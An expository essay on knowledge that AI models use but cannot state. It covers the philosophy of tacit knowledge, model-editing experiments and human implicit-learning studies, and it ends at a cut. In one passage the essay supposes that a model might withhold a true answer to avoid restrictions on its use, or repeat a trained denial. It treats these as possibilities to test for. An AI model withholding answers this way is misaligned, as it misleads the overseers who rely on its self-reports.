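# Knowledge That AI Models Use but Cannot State

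## The difference between using knowledge and stating it

A neural network is a program that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets these weights from examples. A network can learn to rely on a pattern in its examples without being able to describe it. Philosophers have long asked whether a person whose skill relies on a pattern they can't describe knows that pattern, and how anyone could find out. The same questions now apply to neural networks.

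Suppose engineers train a chess network on beginners' games to take in a position and output a probability for each legal move. Beginners often overlook a bishop at the far end of a long diagonal, and when such a bishop is on the board, the network gives the highest probability to the move that loses the queen. It does this even in positions that appear in none of its training games, so something in it must track what beginners miss. This is plausible, because researchers have found chess models whose internal states represent the players' skill. But nobody can ask the network what beginners overlook, because it can't take in or produce sentences.

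The network has procedural competence, meaning reliable performance that depends on a regularity, whether or not the system can describe the regularity. It has no declarative knowledge, meaning knowledge a system can state or use to answer a question.

The difference matters in practice because some designers want AI that works in a technical domain, such as mathematics or chip design, but contains no model of people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant have argued for this on safety grounds. The obvious way to check that a finished system has no such model is to ask it questions about people. The chess network would fail every one of those questions while still predicting human errors, so a designer who relied on this test would wrongly approve it.

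### Some machine-learning vocabulary

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from language models, which work by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model takes a sequence of tokens as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

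Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model picks up whatever regularities help it predict, so nobody has to supply rules of grammar or facts about human nature.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. The examples also influence which questions the assistant declines and how it describes itself.

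Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output. They change from input to input, while in ordinary use the weights stay the same.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a network's activations. They might record a chess network's activations on thousands of positions, half from beginners' games and half from masters' games, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it.

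### Ryle's distinction and his regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that an act is intelligent only because the agent first considers some proposition that guides it. He called a defender of this doctrine an intellectualist. Ryle also used chess as his example. A clever player teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle called having knowledge in this idle way museum-possession, in contrast to workshop-possession. The stupid player is the reverse of the chess network, since he can say a lot about the game but plays it badly.

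Ryle's main argument is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs from three assumptions: that knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, that whoever does the thing uses this knowledge, and that nobody can use knowledge of a proposition without first contemplating it. When a chess player makes a good move, her know-how is knowledge of a proposition (say, that a knight at the edge of the board is badly placed), so she must contemplate that proposition before she moves. But contemplating is also something she can do well or badly, because she has to pick the maxim that fits from all those she has learned. She therefore needs to know how to contemplate, which consists in knowing a further proposition that she must contemplate first. The series has no end, so she never moves. People do move, so at least one assumption must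 be false, and Ryle rejected the idea that know-how consists in knowing propositions.

Ryle's regress argument assumes that people must contemplate a proposition before they can act on their knowledge of it. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes automatically, acting on the knowledge that this opens the door without rehearsing any such proposition. If people can use knowledge of facts without rehearsing it, the regress never starts. Later Ryleans have tried to restart it by assuming only that using a piece of knowledge takes know-how of its own. Jason Stanley, an intellectualist, answers that the same assumption would start a regress for Ryle's know-how too.

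The argument therefore probably fails to prove that know-how is something other than knowledge of facts. It still supports the smaller conclusion that an agent can act on what it knows without first stating it to itself as a proposition, and some scholars think this was all Ryle meant to show. The same is true of language models. A model may write out a rule and then apply it, but it produces each word of that rule by next-token prediction, without first writing out a rule for doing so.

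On Ryle's account, a system can be fully able to perform a task without being able to explain how. Giving advice takes at least three further abilities, which he lists as abstracting, expressing and impressing, and a person can know how to behave without knowing how to advise anyone else. But he did not credit everything that performs with knowledge. He thought a circus seal does its tricks by drill, whereas a recruit who has learned to shoot and read maps can recognise and correct his own mistakes. The chess network may be closer to the seal, and its success on familiar positions will not show whether it is.

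Ryle also dismissed the suggestion that the skilful player knows the maxims "implicitly", calling it a shuffle, or evasion. Its defenders assume that know-how must reduce to knowledge of propositions and concede that nobody can find the player acknowledging any, but they don't explain why someone who did acknowledge them might still play foolishly. Anyone who claims that a network has unstated knowledge of a rule has to answer this objection.

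### Knowing more than one can tell

Ryle held that experts can only show what they know. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* from a similar observation, that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that we can pick out a face we know from a million others without being able to say how.

Polanyi's explanation, in a paper for *Reviews of Modern Physics*, distinguishes what a person attends to from what she relies on while attending to it. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on the eyes, the mouth and the distances between them. She can say what she attends to, but she is uncertain about, or wholly ignorant of, the things she only relies on. If she turns her full attention to one of them, it loses the connection to the whole that made it useful.

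This account predicts the right outcome for a network, but perhaps for the wrong reason, because nothing in the chess network obviously corresponds to a person attending to the whole at the expense of the parts. If a network cannot report what it relies on, the explanation has to come from how it was built and trained. Polanyi's example also shows that how much someone can tell depends on how a test tries to draw the knowledge out (the elicitation format), since a witness who cannot describe a face may still recognise it in a row of photographs.

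### Stanley and Williamson's reply

For decades most philosophers sided with Ryle. Then, in their 2001 paper *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. On their account, knowing how to swim is knowing that some particular way of swimming is a way for you to swim.

An obvious objection to Stanley and Williamson's view is that someone can know the relevant proposition and still not know how to do the task. For example, an instructor might point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a learner that this is a way he could swim too. The learner could believe it and still drown. Stanley and Williamson's defenders reply that he knows the proposition, but not under the "practical mode of presentation" that a swimmer has, and watching does not give him that. Critics have found this notion obscure or circular, since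 such a mode looks a lot like know-how under another name, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argued that no appeal to such modes solves the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the notion by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a given system can execute, so a system that represents a task this way can perform it. The comparison suits a neural network rather well, except that a trained network contains no list of instructions that anybody wrote.

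If know-how is knowledge of a proposition, we need to explain why so many skilled people cannot state it. One reply is that knowing how to perform a task is different from knowing how to explain the performance. Stanley adds that skilled people can always say something. On his view, even a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his moves and say "This is the way I fight against a southpaw" has expressed a piece of knowledge. But as the Encyclopedia entry notes, a single performance may show only part of a way of fighting, so pointing at it does not pick out the general way. The chess network can express even less than the boxer, because it can only produce a move, which is one instance of what beginners do.

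Skilled people may also describe what they do incorrectly. Ball players about to make a catch shift their gaze ahead of the ball, but they believe they track it the whole time, so they would give the wrong answer if asked how they do it. Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson used this case against intellectualism. Intellectualists reply that a player can hold a false belief about his method and also, in a less demanding sense of "belief", a correct one that shows in how he acts.

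The intellectualist position has changed since Ryle attacked it. The version that Bengson and Moffett (2011) state in *Knowing How* does not require conscious rehearsal. It holds that an action exercises know-how if an internal state with relevant propositional content causes it in the appropriate way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that recasting the dispute in terms of inner representations begs the question against him. That may be right as a reading of Ryle, but the recast version is more useful for studying networks because it is a claim about causes inside a system, and researchers can measure and alter what happens inside a network.

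On either view, a system that cannot explain what it does may still know how to do it, but the disagreement affects what an investigator should do next. If Ryle is right, she should test the performance more widely, on new positions and with chances to correct mistakes, and should not expect to find a hidden rule behind it. If Stanley and Williamson are right, and their account extends to machines at all, the knowledge has content that a sentence might express, and she can hope to find the internal state that carries it.

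### Five reasons for a failed answer

These philosophers mostly had in mind people who share a language with the questioner and have no reason to hide anything. A model may fail a question for reasons that have little to do with the limits of articulation, which here means correctly stating in words the rule that a system follows. Suppose we ask several systems that all predict beginners' chess moves well which mistakes beginners make.

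A system may be unable to state what it knows because it lacks the words or the output channel. The original chess network, for example, is certain to fail when asked, so we can't learn from its failure what knowledge it uses.

The system may instead fail to understand the question. A language model trained on game notation and very little English may be unable to interpret it, and a model with better English may take "beginners" to mean people in their very first game. Rewording the question sometimes fixes this. Another check is to ask a question of the same form whose answer the model is known to have. If the model fails that one too, the form of the question is probably an obstacle.

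A third possibility is that the information does not reach the process that produces answers. The model has the words and understands the question. It predicts a beginner's blunder when it reads the record of a chess game, but when asked about beginners in English, it draws on what chess books say about them and not on the information behind its predictions. The answer may then be fluent, plausible and at odds with those predictions, much like the ball players' account of their eyes. The boundary between knowledge a model can state and knowledge it cannot is not sharp. Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, call a representation explicit if the agent can express it in language with relatively little computation, and implicit if the agent cannot express it or needs a lot of computation to do so. By that measure, a model that fails when it must answer at once but succeeds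 after pages of intermediate work began with implicit knowledge and made it explicit.

Training may also have taught the model to give an answer that doesn't reflect the knowledge it uses. If the fine-tuning examples include many replies saying that a chess assistant knows nothing about people, the model will tend to give that reply regardless of what its predictions depend on. The information may be available when the model produces its answer and still be overridden by the trained response.

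Finally, the model may withhold the answer, giving a false or empty reply because of what a true one would lead to, such as restrictions on its use. If a true answer no longer has those consequences, the model may give an answer it was withholding, whereas a trained denial should persist. To withhold an answer, the model has to represent both the answer and the effects of giving it, so a claim that a model is withholding needs more evidence than a claim that it misread the question.

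In the narrow sense, a model is unable to state what it knows only when the information doesn't reach the process that produces its answers. A model that repeats a denial it was trained to give, or that withholds what it knows, could produce the statement. A model that has no output channel for answering, or doesn't understand the question, hasn't been properly tested. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and removing one may expose another. For example, if engineers connected the chess network to a language model, the combined system could answer in sentences, but those sentences might still never include the information the network uses about beginners.

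## When a system counts as having tacit knowledge of a rule

Ryle complained that saying a skilful player knows the maxims "implicitly" explains nothing. Suppose the chess network's predictions agree with the rule "beginners overlook a bishop at the far end of a long diagonal", and someone concludes that the network implicitly knows that rule. If bishops are the only distant attackers in the test positions, the predictions may agree equally well with the rule "beginners overlook any attacker more than four squares away". To decide which rule the network knows, if either, we need an account of what makes it true that a system follows one rule rather than another that gives the same results.

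### Fitting and guiding

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine questioned the linguist Noam Chomsky's claim that people speak their language by using tacit knowledge of grammatical rules they can't state. Behaviour fits a rule whenever it conforms to it, as a falling stone conforms to the law of falling bodies. A rule guides behaviour only when it helps to produce that behaviour, as it clearly does when a person knows the rule, can state it and applies it. It is less clear whether the rules of a grammar guide speakers, because their sentences also fit any other set of rules that permits exactly the same sentences, and speakers can't tell us which set they use.

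More testing can sometimes distinguish between rules that have fitted a system's behaviour so far. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits both the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules. But if two sets of rules give the same answer for every possible input, a fixed system's outputs can't be evidence for one over the other.

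### Evans's hundred-sentence language

The British philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine in 1981 with a small artificial language. It has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are a hundred sentences. Those containing "a" are about John and those containing "b" are about Harry. "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

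One theory of this language, which we can call the sentence theory, has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. The first axiom is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, the second is that "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald, and so on.

The word theory has an axiom for each of the twenty words, for example that "a" refers to John and that "F" applies to a thing if and only if the thing is bald. It also needs a rule of combination: a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. The axioms for "a" and "F" and this rule together imply that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The sentence theory has this result as an axiom, and the same is true for the other ninety-nine sentences. Asking a speaker what the sentences mean will therefore never reveal which theory describes her.

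Evans proposed that the theories differ in what they imply about the speaker's internal states. *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) summarises his view as holding that tacit knowledge of the axioms consists in dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and that a satisfactory theory has to respect the causal structure of the physical states that constitute those dispositions. If the word theory is right about a speaker, she has a separate state for each word, and the state for "a" is involved whenever she understands any of the ten sentences containing "a". If the sentence theory is right, she has a hundred separate states. The theories therefore make different predictions about how she learns the language, loses it and corrects mistakes.

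A speaker with a state for each word who has learned "Fb" and "Ga" can understand "Fa" the first time she hears it. She can learn the whole language from as few as ten sentences, if together they contain all twenty words. To do this, she must be able to tell which part of each sentence's meaning belongs to the name. A speaker with a state for each sentence has to learn all hundred sentences separately.

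If damage destroys the word-by-word speaker's states for *r* names and *c* predicates, she can still understand (10 − *r*)(10 − *c*) sentences. She loses ten sentences if her state for "a" is destroyed, and nineteen if her states for both "a" and "F" are destroyed. Only the sentence-by-sentence speaker can lose "Fa" alone in this way, because her state for "Fa" is used for no other sentence.

The two speakers also revise their knowledge differently. If both discover that "Fa" really means that James is bald, the word-by-word speaker changes her state for "a" and so takes "Ga" to be about James too. The sentence-by-sentence speaker changes only the entry for "Fa" and still thinks that "Ga" is about John.

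Some of these predictions are better evidence than others. A speaker could have a hundred separate entries and a clerical routine that works out and rewrites the related entries whenever she learns or corrects one. She would learn and revise just like someone with a state for each word. Damage would distinguish the two, because destroying her entry for "Fa" would leave the other ninety-nine intact as long as the routine didn't repair it. Even perfectly consistent answers from a network can mislead if all hundred sentences occur in its training set, because the network may have stored each one separately.

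### Davies's three conditions

The philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's idea in papers of 1987 and 1990, and asked when it applies to neural networks, then often called connectionist networks. According to Budding, he placed tacit knowledge between two other ways of having a rule. A system with explicit knowledge contains a representation of the rule that it retrieves and uses, as a program might look up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A system that merely conforms to the rule produces the right outputs, for whatever reason. Davies set three requirements for tacit knowledge.

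The easiest condition to satisfy is semantic description, which requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. The chess network satisfies it because its inputs represent positions and its outputs represent moves.

Davies's main condition is causal systematicity, which applies to a set of input–output transitions that share a pattern, such as the ten in which a sentence containing "a" leads to a belief about John. The process is causally systematic relative to that pattern if a single component of the system "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions", but not if ten components each handle one sentence.

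The common component depends on the syntactic structure of the inputs. All the inputs that fall under the rule must share some physical property that makes the system process them in the same way. In Evans's language, that property could be the letter "a". Davies is not using "syntactic" to refer to grammar here.

A system can be causally systematic for one pattern but not for another. A machine for Evans's language might have ten compartments, one for each name, that each store who the name refers to and a separate copy of what every predicate means. This machine is systematic for names but not for predicates, because it uses a different copy of the entry for "F" with each name. A claim that a system has tacit knowledge is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which rule the system knows.

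Two programs could print the same translation for every sentence of Evans's language but work differently. A look-up table stores a hundred finished translations, while a compositional program stores twenty word meanings and combines them. If an engineer changes "John" to "James" in one entry of the table, only one translation changes. The same change to the compositional program's entry for "a" alters ten translations.

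The table isn't systematic in the relevant sense, because that requires a common component that corresponds to the rule in question. The same search routine finds all hundred entries, so it is a common component of a kind, but disabling it would stop every translation. The routine therefore doesn't correspond to the pattern "sentences with 'a' are about John" any more than to the pattern for "b".

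Davies doubted that connectionist networks could satisfy these conditions. Many of them use distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity across many units stands for each thing and each unit takes part in many patterns. The pattern for a word shifts with its context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Davies inferred that the inputs about coffee share no single property. Without a shared property, nothing guarantees that they all engage the same component, so the network lacks syntactic structure and therefore causal systematicity. He thought it was at best approximately true to say that such a network tacitly knows a rule.

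### Schröder's objection

If Davies is right, a distributed network and a look-up table both fail the test. Schröder objected in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) that this groups two very different kinds of system together. Evans's predictions support the objection. A distributed network trained on sixty of the hundred sentences may handle many of the other forty correctly, and damage to it often makes many answers slightly worse. A table has no answer for a sentence that nobody entered, and losing one entry doesn't affect the rest. In both respects the network is closer to the speaker with a state for each word.

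Schröder proposed to repair the criterion by reinterpreting causal systematicity. He linked his version to the idea that one underlying physical structure, or categorical base, can give a thing several dispositions, as the structure of a metal makes it conduct both heat and electricity. In a network, the same set of weights could then be the common basis of many transitions, even if the activity takes a slightly different course in each.

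With this repair, though, too many rules could easily count as tacitly known. Nearly every output of a neural network depends on most of its weights, so if a shared physical basis were enough, a network would have tacit knowledge of every rule its behaviour fits. Quine's distinction would then disappear. To keep it, we must also require that changing some part or aspect of the basis would change the transitions that fall under the rule and leave the others mostly as they were.

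Schröder also suggested that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without having causal effects on its own. This would protect claims of tacit knowledge when nobody can find a component that corresponds to the rule. But it gives up the advantage of Davies's approach, which is that a claim of tacit knowledge makes a prediction that can turn out false.

### Knowledge without belief

Even if a system passes the test and one mechanism produces every judgement that falls under a rule, many philosophers would hesitate to say the system knows the rule, because knowing something normally involves believing it. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, described a large class of psychological states that carry information and help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He called them subdoxastic, from the Greek word for belief.

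One of his examples comes from experiments by Bela Julesz, who showed each of a viewer's eyes a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, the viewer saw that section floating in front of or behind the rest. Some state in the visual system presumably registers the displacement, but the viewer can report only the depth. Another example is an experiment in which E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men regularly found the retouched face more attractive but could not say why. The states that store a speaker's grammatical rules, if such states exist, are a further example.

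According to Stich, subdoxastic states lack two features of ordinary beliefs. People can usually report what they believe and become conscious of it, and they can combine almost any belief with others to reach new conclusions. To illustrate the second difference, he describes an English speaker whose language system stores some grammatical rule *r*. She comes to believe that if *r* is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believed *r*, she would probably conclude that he is. But having *r* stored does not lead her to that conclusion, even though it affects how she understands every sentence she hears.

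This seems a good objection to calling the stored rule a belief. It doesn't count against Davies's criterion, because he doesn't mention belief in any of his conditions. Stich allows that subdoxastic states represent information, cause beliefs and may take part in limited inferences of their own. His opponent Gilbert Harman had argued that the states involved in perception, including the stimulation of the retina, count as beliefs because the perceiver uses them in inference. Stich replied that we should give up the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. If we accept his reply, a thinker can tacitly know a rule that is isolated from most of their thoughts.

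Budding takes a similar view. She notes that speakers may lack the concepts needed to specify a rule of their grammar, which makes it odd to say they believe it. She keeps the term "tacit knowledge" because both Davies and AI researchers use it, and she leaves open whether these states count as knowledge in a stronger sense. Attributing tacit knowledge to a system therefore lets us predict less than attributing a belief would. If the chess network had a belief about beginners, we could expect it to use that belief wherever it was relevant, whereas with only tacit knowledge, we can expect the rule to affect its move predictions and perhaps nothing else.

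Stich would still count a state as a belief if some mechanism blocked the subject's access to it, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with unconscious beliefs. A language model trained to deny what it knows might be in a similar position, in which case its denial would not show that the underlying state is isolated. Stich also considers an experimenter who draws the attention of one of Hess's subjects to the pupils. The subject may then notice the difference, but Stich thinks the question starts a process that forms a new belief instead of retrieving an existing one. A correct answer may therefore be partly a product of the question.

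A state can also have one of the two features without the other. An article on the Brains Blog with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge that a grammatical principle is true but doesn't draw the conclusion about Chomsky from it. Stating a rule on request and reasoning with it are also separate abilities in a language model, so testing one does not show whether the model has the other.

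### Do transformers meet the conditions?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector at each position separately.

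Budding argues that transformers can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Their inputs and outputs are words, so they meet his requirement of semantic description. She thinks his requirement of syntactic structure is too strict. Her weaker version requires the model to place inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space, so that they tend to go through similar processing. Embeddings meet this requirement because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

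Closeness alone looks too weak a condition, because "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings, but a model often has to treat them in opposite ways. A better reply to Davies is that two patterns can differ as wholes and still share the property that determines their effect. Suppose the vectors for "coffee" in two contexts are *c* + *e₁* and *c* + *e₂*, where *e₁* and *e₂* reflect the context. A later unit multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. If its weights give zero for both *e₁* and *e₂*, the unit responds only to *c*, and so responds identically in the two contexts. In most transformers, a token also gets the same embedding wherever it occurs, and context alters the vector only in later layers. So Davies's strict condition may hold at the input for single words, and the hard cases are paraphrases that have no words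 in common.

Budding's case for causal systematicity relies on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They wanted to find where the model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted its activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations bit by bit to see which ones brought it back. MLPs in the middle layers were important. Meng and colleagues suggested that such an MLP works as a memory in which a vector for the subject, the key, retrieves a vector for the subject's properties, the value.

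They then edited the memory by changing the weights of one MLP so that the key for the Eiffel Tower retrieved a value that led the model to place it in Rome. The model gave the new answer for the original prompt and usually for paraphrases, while answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model also wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. Budding concludes that the MLP acts as a kind of causal common factor. She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, since some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases and some affected unrelated answers.

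Let *W* be the matrix of weights that turns a key *k* into the value *Wk*. Meng and colleagues used a rank-one edit, which adds the product of two vectors to *W*. To make the tower's key *k\** retrieve the new value *v\**, the edit has to add *dqᵀ*, where *d* = *v\** − *Wk\** and *q* is a vector scaled so that *q·k\** = 1. Any other key *k* then retrieves *Wk* + (*q·k*)*d*, so how much the edit affects a prompt at this layer depends only on *q·k*. The change is almost complete for paraphrases where *q·k* is close to 1 and almost zero for prompts where it is close to 0.

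When the new answer carries over to paraphrases, that is evidence that the paraphrases produce similar keys at the edited layer and that later layers use what those keys retrieve. But the old answer, "Paris", may have come from elsewhere in the model, and the edit may only add a signal for "Rome" strong enough to override it. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work and found that edits in other places were about as effective, so success in editing a layer is poor evidence that the layer held the fact. Budding accepts that the tracing method may not reliably locate the common factor, which could be spread over several layers that do overlapping work.

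It is also unclear which rule the shared mechanism would correspond to. In Evans's language, the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is like the single sentence "Fa", and the paraphrases are different ways of writing it. A machine with a hundred separate entries, each reachable through several wordings, would pass the paraphrase test and still be the machine that the sentence theory describes. The experiments therefore support a common mechanism for one fact across many wordings, which a table of memorised strings lacks. They don't show a common mechanism across facts, such as one that takes any landmark to its city. Arithmetic is a better place to look for a mechanism that general, because a model can add numbers in combinations that weren't in its training data.

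The example is also limited as a case of knowledge that a model can't state, because GPT-J could state where the Eiffel Tower was. By "tacit," Budding mainly means that an observer can't read the knowledge off the weights without a good deal of interpretation, whereas a programmer can read the entries of a database. Davies's conditions concern the mechanism behind an answer and don't address whether the system can put the rule into words. To show that a model knows a rule it can't state, an experimenter needs both evidence of the mechanism and a fair verbal test that the model fails.

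### What the criterion requires of an experimenter

Evans had to imagine damage to his speakers, but researchers can switch off part of a neural network and then restore it. In the chess network, they might use half of their positions with a distant bishop to find a component that seems to carry the information that a beginner will miss the bishop's attack, and then switch that component off. If it is a causal common factor for the bishop rule, the network should stop predicting the blunder in the other half of these positions, while its predictions in unrelated positions barely change. Switching off other components of similar size should not have this effect.

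A negative result is harder to interpret. If the blunders remain, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong component, or another part of the network may perform the same function, in which case both have to be switched off. A positive result can also mislead, because an intervention may push activations to values that never occur in normal use. Budding notes that it isn't clear how far the interventions common in machine learning justify causal conclusions.

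Interventions can also help researchers choose between the two rules that fit the network's original test results equally well. If the network also predicts oversights in new positions with distant rooks and queens, that would favour the rule about any distant attacker as a description of its behaviour. But the network might still have either one mechanism for all distant attackers or a separate one for each kind of piece. If switching off the component found with bishops also removes the predicted oversights of rooks and queens, and leaves other predictions unchanged, that is good evidence of a shared mechanism.

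## Human experiments on learning without verbal report

Since the 1960s, psychologists have argued about how to show that a person knows something they can't put into words. Arthur Reber introduced the term "implicit learning" for learning without awareness of what is being learned. Later experimenters made many of the mistakes that researchers could make with a language model. Reber and most of his successors wanted to know whether people can learn unconsciously. Whether people can state what they have learned is a different question, and some of the evidence bears on only one of the two.

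### The classic experiments

In 1967 Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar, a diagram of points connected by arrows that each carry a letter. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down the letters produces a grammatical string. In a grammar that several later experiments used, MTTV is grammatical and MXVT is not. After his subjects had memorised the strings, Reber told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge whether 44 new strings followed the same rules. They got 79% right, well above chance, but could not say what the rules were.

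Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) had people run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, they chose the size of the workforce and saw how much sugar the factory produced, trying to bring output to a target. Workforce and output each had twelve levels. If *W* is the current workforce and *P* the previous output, the new output was 2*W* − *P* + *r*, where *r* was randomly −1, 0 or 1, so the same workforce can give different outputs on different turns. Ignoring *r*, a workforce of 8 gives an output of 10 if the previous output was 6, and then an output of 6 on the next turn. In another version, people tried to make a simulated person friendly. Performance improved with practice, but scores on a questionnaire about how the system worked did not. When Berry and Broadbent explained the system to people, their questionnaire scores rose but their control did not improve.

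Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer (1987) used a simpler task. A signal appeared at one of four positions, A to D, and the subject pressed the matching key as fast as possible. The positions followed a ten-step sequence, DBCACBDCBA, that repeated without a break. People who saw this sequence sped up more than people who saw random positions. In a later version of the experiment, this held even for people who reported noticing no sequence.

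Other evidence came from people with amnesia. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire (1980) had amnesic patients practise reading mirror-reversed words. The patients improved about as fast as other people and kept the skill for months, although they remembered the words poorly. Cohen and Squire used Ryle's terms to describe this as a dissociation between knowing how and knowing that. Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Squire (1992) later had amnesic patients study strings that followed an artificial grammar. The patients judged whether new strings followed the grammar about as well as other people did, but they were worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

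The amnesia results are weaker evidence of unstated knowledge than they seem, because a patient who forgets the whole training session may still be able to state what it taught, such as that T often follows M. Similarly, a language model can state that Paris is the capital of France but usually can't identify the documents it learned this from.

### Asking about the wrong information

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argued that none of this work had established unconscious learning. They accepted that people often perform better than they can report, but thought the verbal tests were usually too poor to support any conclusion about awareness. One of their two requirements for a better test, the information criterion, is that the verbal test must cover the same information that drives the performance.

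In a series of experiments from the 1950s, people said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. The subjects began to say more plurals but apparently could not report that the murmur followed plurals. In 1961 Don Dulany showed that they were following a different hypothesis, that the experimenter approved when they stayed within one category of things. Someone who heard "umhmm" after "emeralds" went on to "rubies", which is also a plural. The subjects knew which rule they were following, even though it was not the experimenter's rule.

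Something similar may have happened with Reber's grammar. Some pairs of letters occur often in grammatical strings and others never do, so a person who has learned only the pairs can judge most strings correctly. Perruchet reviews the evidence for this explanation in *Implicit Learning* (2008), including his 1990 experiment with Pacteau. They trained one group on whole strings and another on only the pairs from those strings, and the two groups judged new strings equally well. The second group never saw a whole string during training, so it could not have learned rules about whole strings.

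People can also report on pairs when asked. After training on whole strings, Perruchet and Pacteau's subjects rated how familiar various pairs looked, and only 3 of the 25 pairs from the training strings seemed less familiar than any new pair. Reber's dissociation therefore fails the information criterion, because his subjects could not state the rules of the grammar but probably weren't using them either.

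Knowledge of letter pairs does not fully explain how people judge the strings. If the experimenter consistently replaces the letters, for example changing every M to a C, people still judge the new strings better than chance, so they must have learned something more abstract than which letters go together. Altmann and colleagues even found some transfer from letters to musical tones. But that gain was only about five percentage points, and Shanks and St. John suggest that it could come from a few simple facts, such as that a string never begins with the same symbol twice. People might well be able to state such a fact if asked.

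Nissen and Bullemer's sequence has a similar flaw. B and C each occur three times in every ten steps, while A and D each occur twice, so a person can speed up just by expecting B and C more often. Shanks and other colleagues ran a control group that saw the positions in a random order with the same frequencies. People who had seen the real sequence but could not report it did not speed up measurably more than this control group. They may have learned only the frequencies, which they were not asked to report.

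In the sugar factory, people may have memorised successful moves, such as choosing a workforce of 8 when the last output was 7, without working out any equation. This would explain both of Berry and Broadbent's results. Practice would add memorised moves without improving people's answers about the system's structure, and an explanation of the structure would improve their answers without adding moves. Shanks and St. John offer this as a possibility, and the original experiments can't rule it out.

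### Asking in a way that misses the knowledge

A question about the right information can still fail to bring it out. The sensitivity criterion requires the verbal test to detect the information as well as the performance test does. During the sequence task, the subject sees the screen, has the keys under their fingers and has just responded to the previous positions, all of which can remind them of what came next in training. An open question at the end of the experiment provides none of these reminders. Thomas Nelson showed in 1978 that recognition tests detected memories that free recall missed, while free recall detected none that recognition missed.

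Willingham and colleagues (1989) followed the sequence task with a more sensitive test. Using the same screen and keys, but without time pressure, people predicted where the next signal would appear. Those who had reported no sequence got 42.6% of their predictions right in the first block, against 38.7% for people with no training. The difference was not statistically significant, and Willingham and colleagues concluded that the first group had no explicit knowledge of the sequence. When Shanks and his colleagues repeated the experiment, people who had reported no sequence averaged 5.7 correct in their first ten predictions, against 2.7 for untrained people. The people who had reported no sequence therefore had knowledge that they could use to predict but that the interview had not detected.

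Defenders of implicit learning reply that a prediction test may also be sensitive to unconscious knowledge. Some subjects in a similar experiment said that their fingers were doing the job by themselves, and perhaps the same thing happens when subjects make predictions. Shanks and St. John admit that they assume only conscious knowledge affects the prediction test, and that this assumption may be wrong. But if we reject all such tests, we are left with open-ended questions, which are unlikely ever to be sensitive enough to detect everything subjects consciously know.

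This dispute about what people are conscious of is hard to settle, but it matters less if the question is what they can state. A correct prediction isn't a description of the sequence, so these people may really have been unable to give one. But anyone who concluded from their interviews that they knew nothing about the sequence would have been wrong.

### Guessing, confidence and control

In the 1990s, Zoltan Dienes and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each judgement instead of asking them about the rules. Their guess criterion uses only the trials on which a person says they were guessing. If someone calls 100 judgements guesses and gets 65 of them right when chance is 50, they seem to have knowledge they don't know they have. Their zero-correlation criterion is met when a person's confidence is unrelated to whether their judgements are right.

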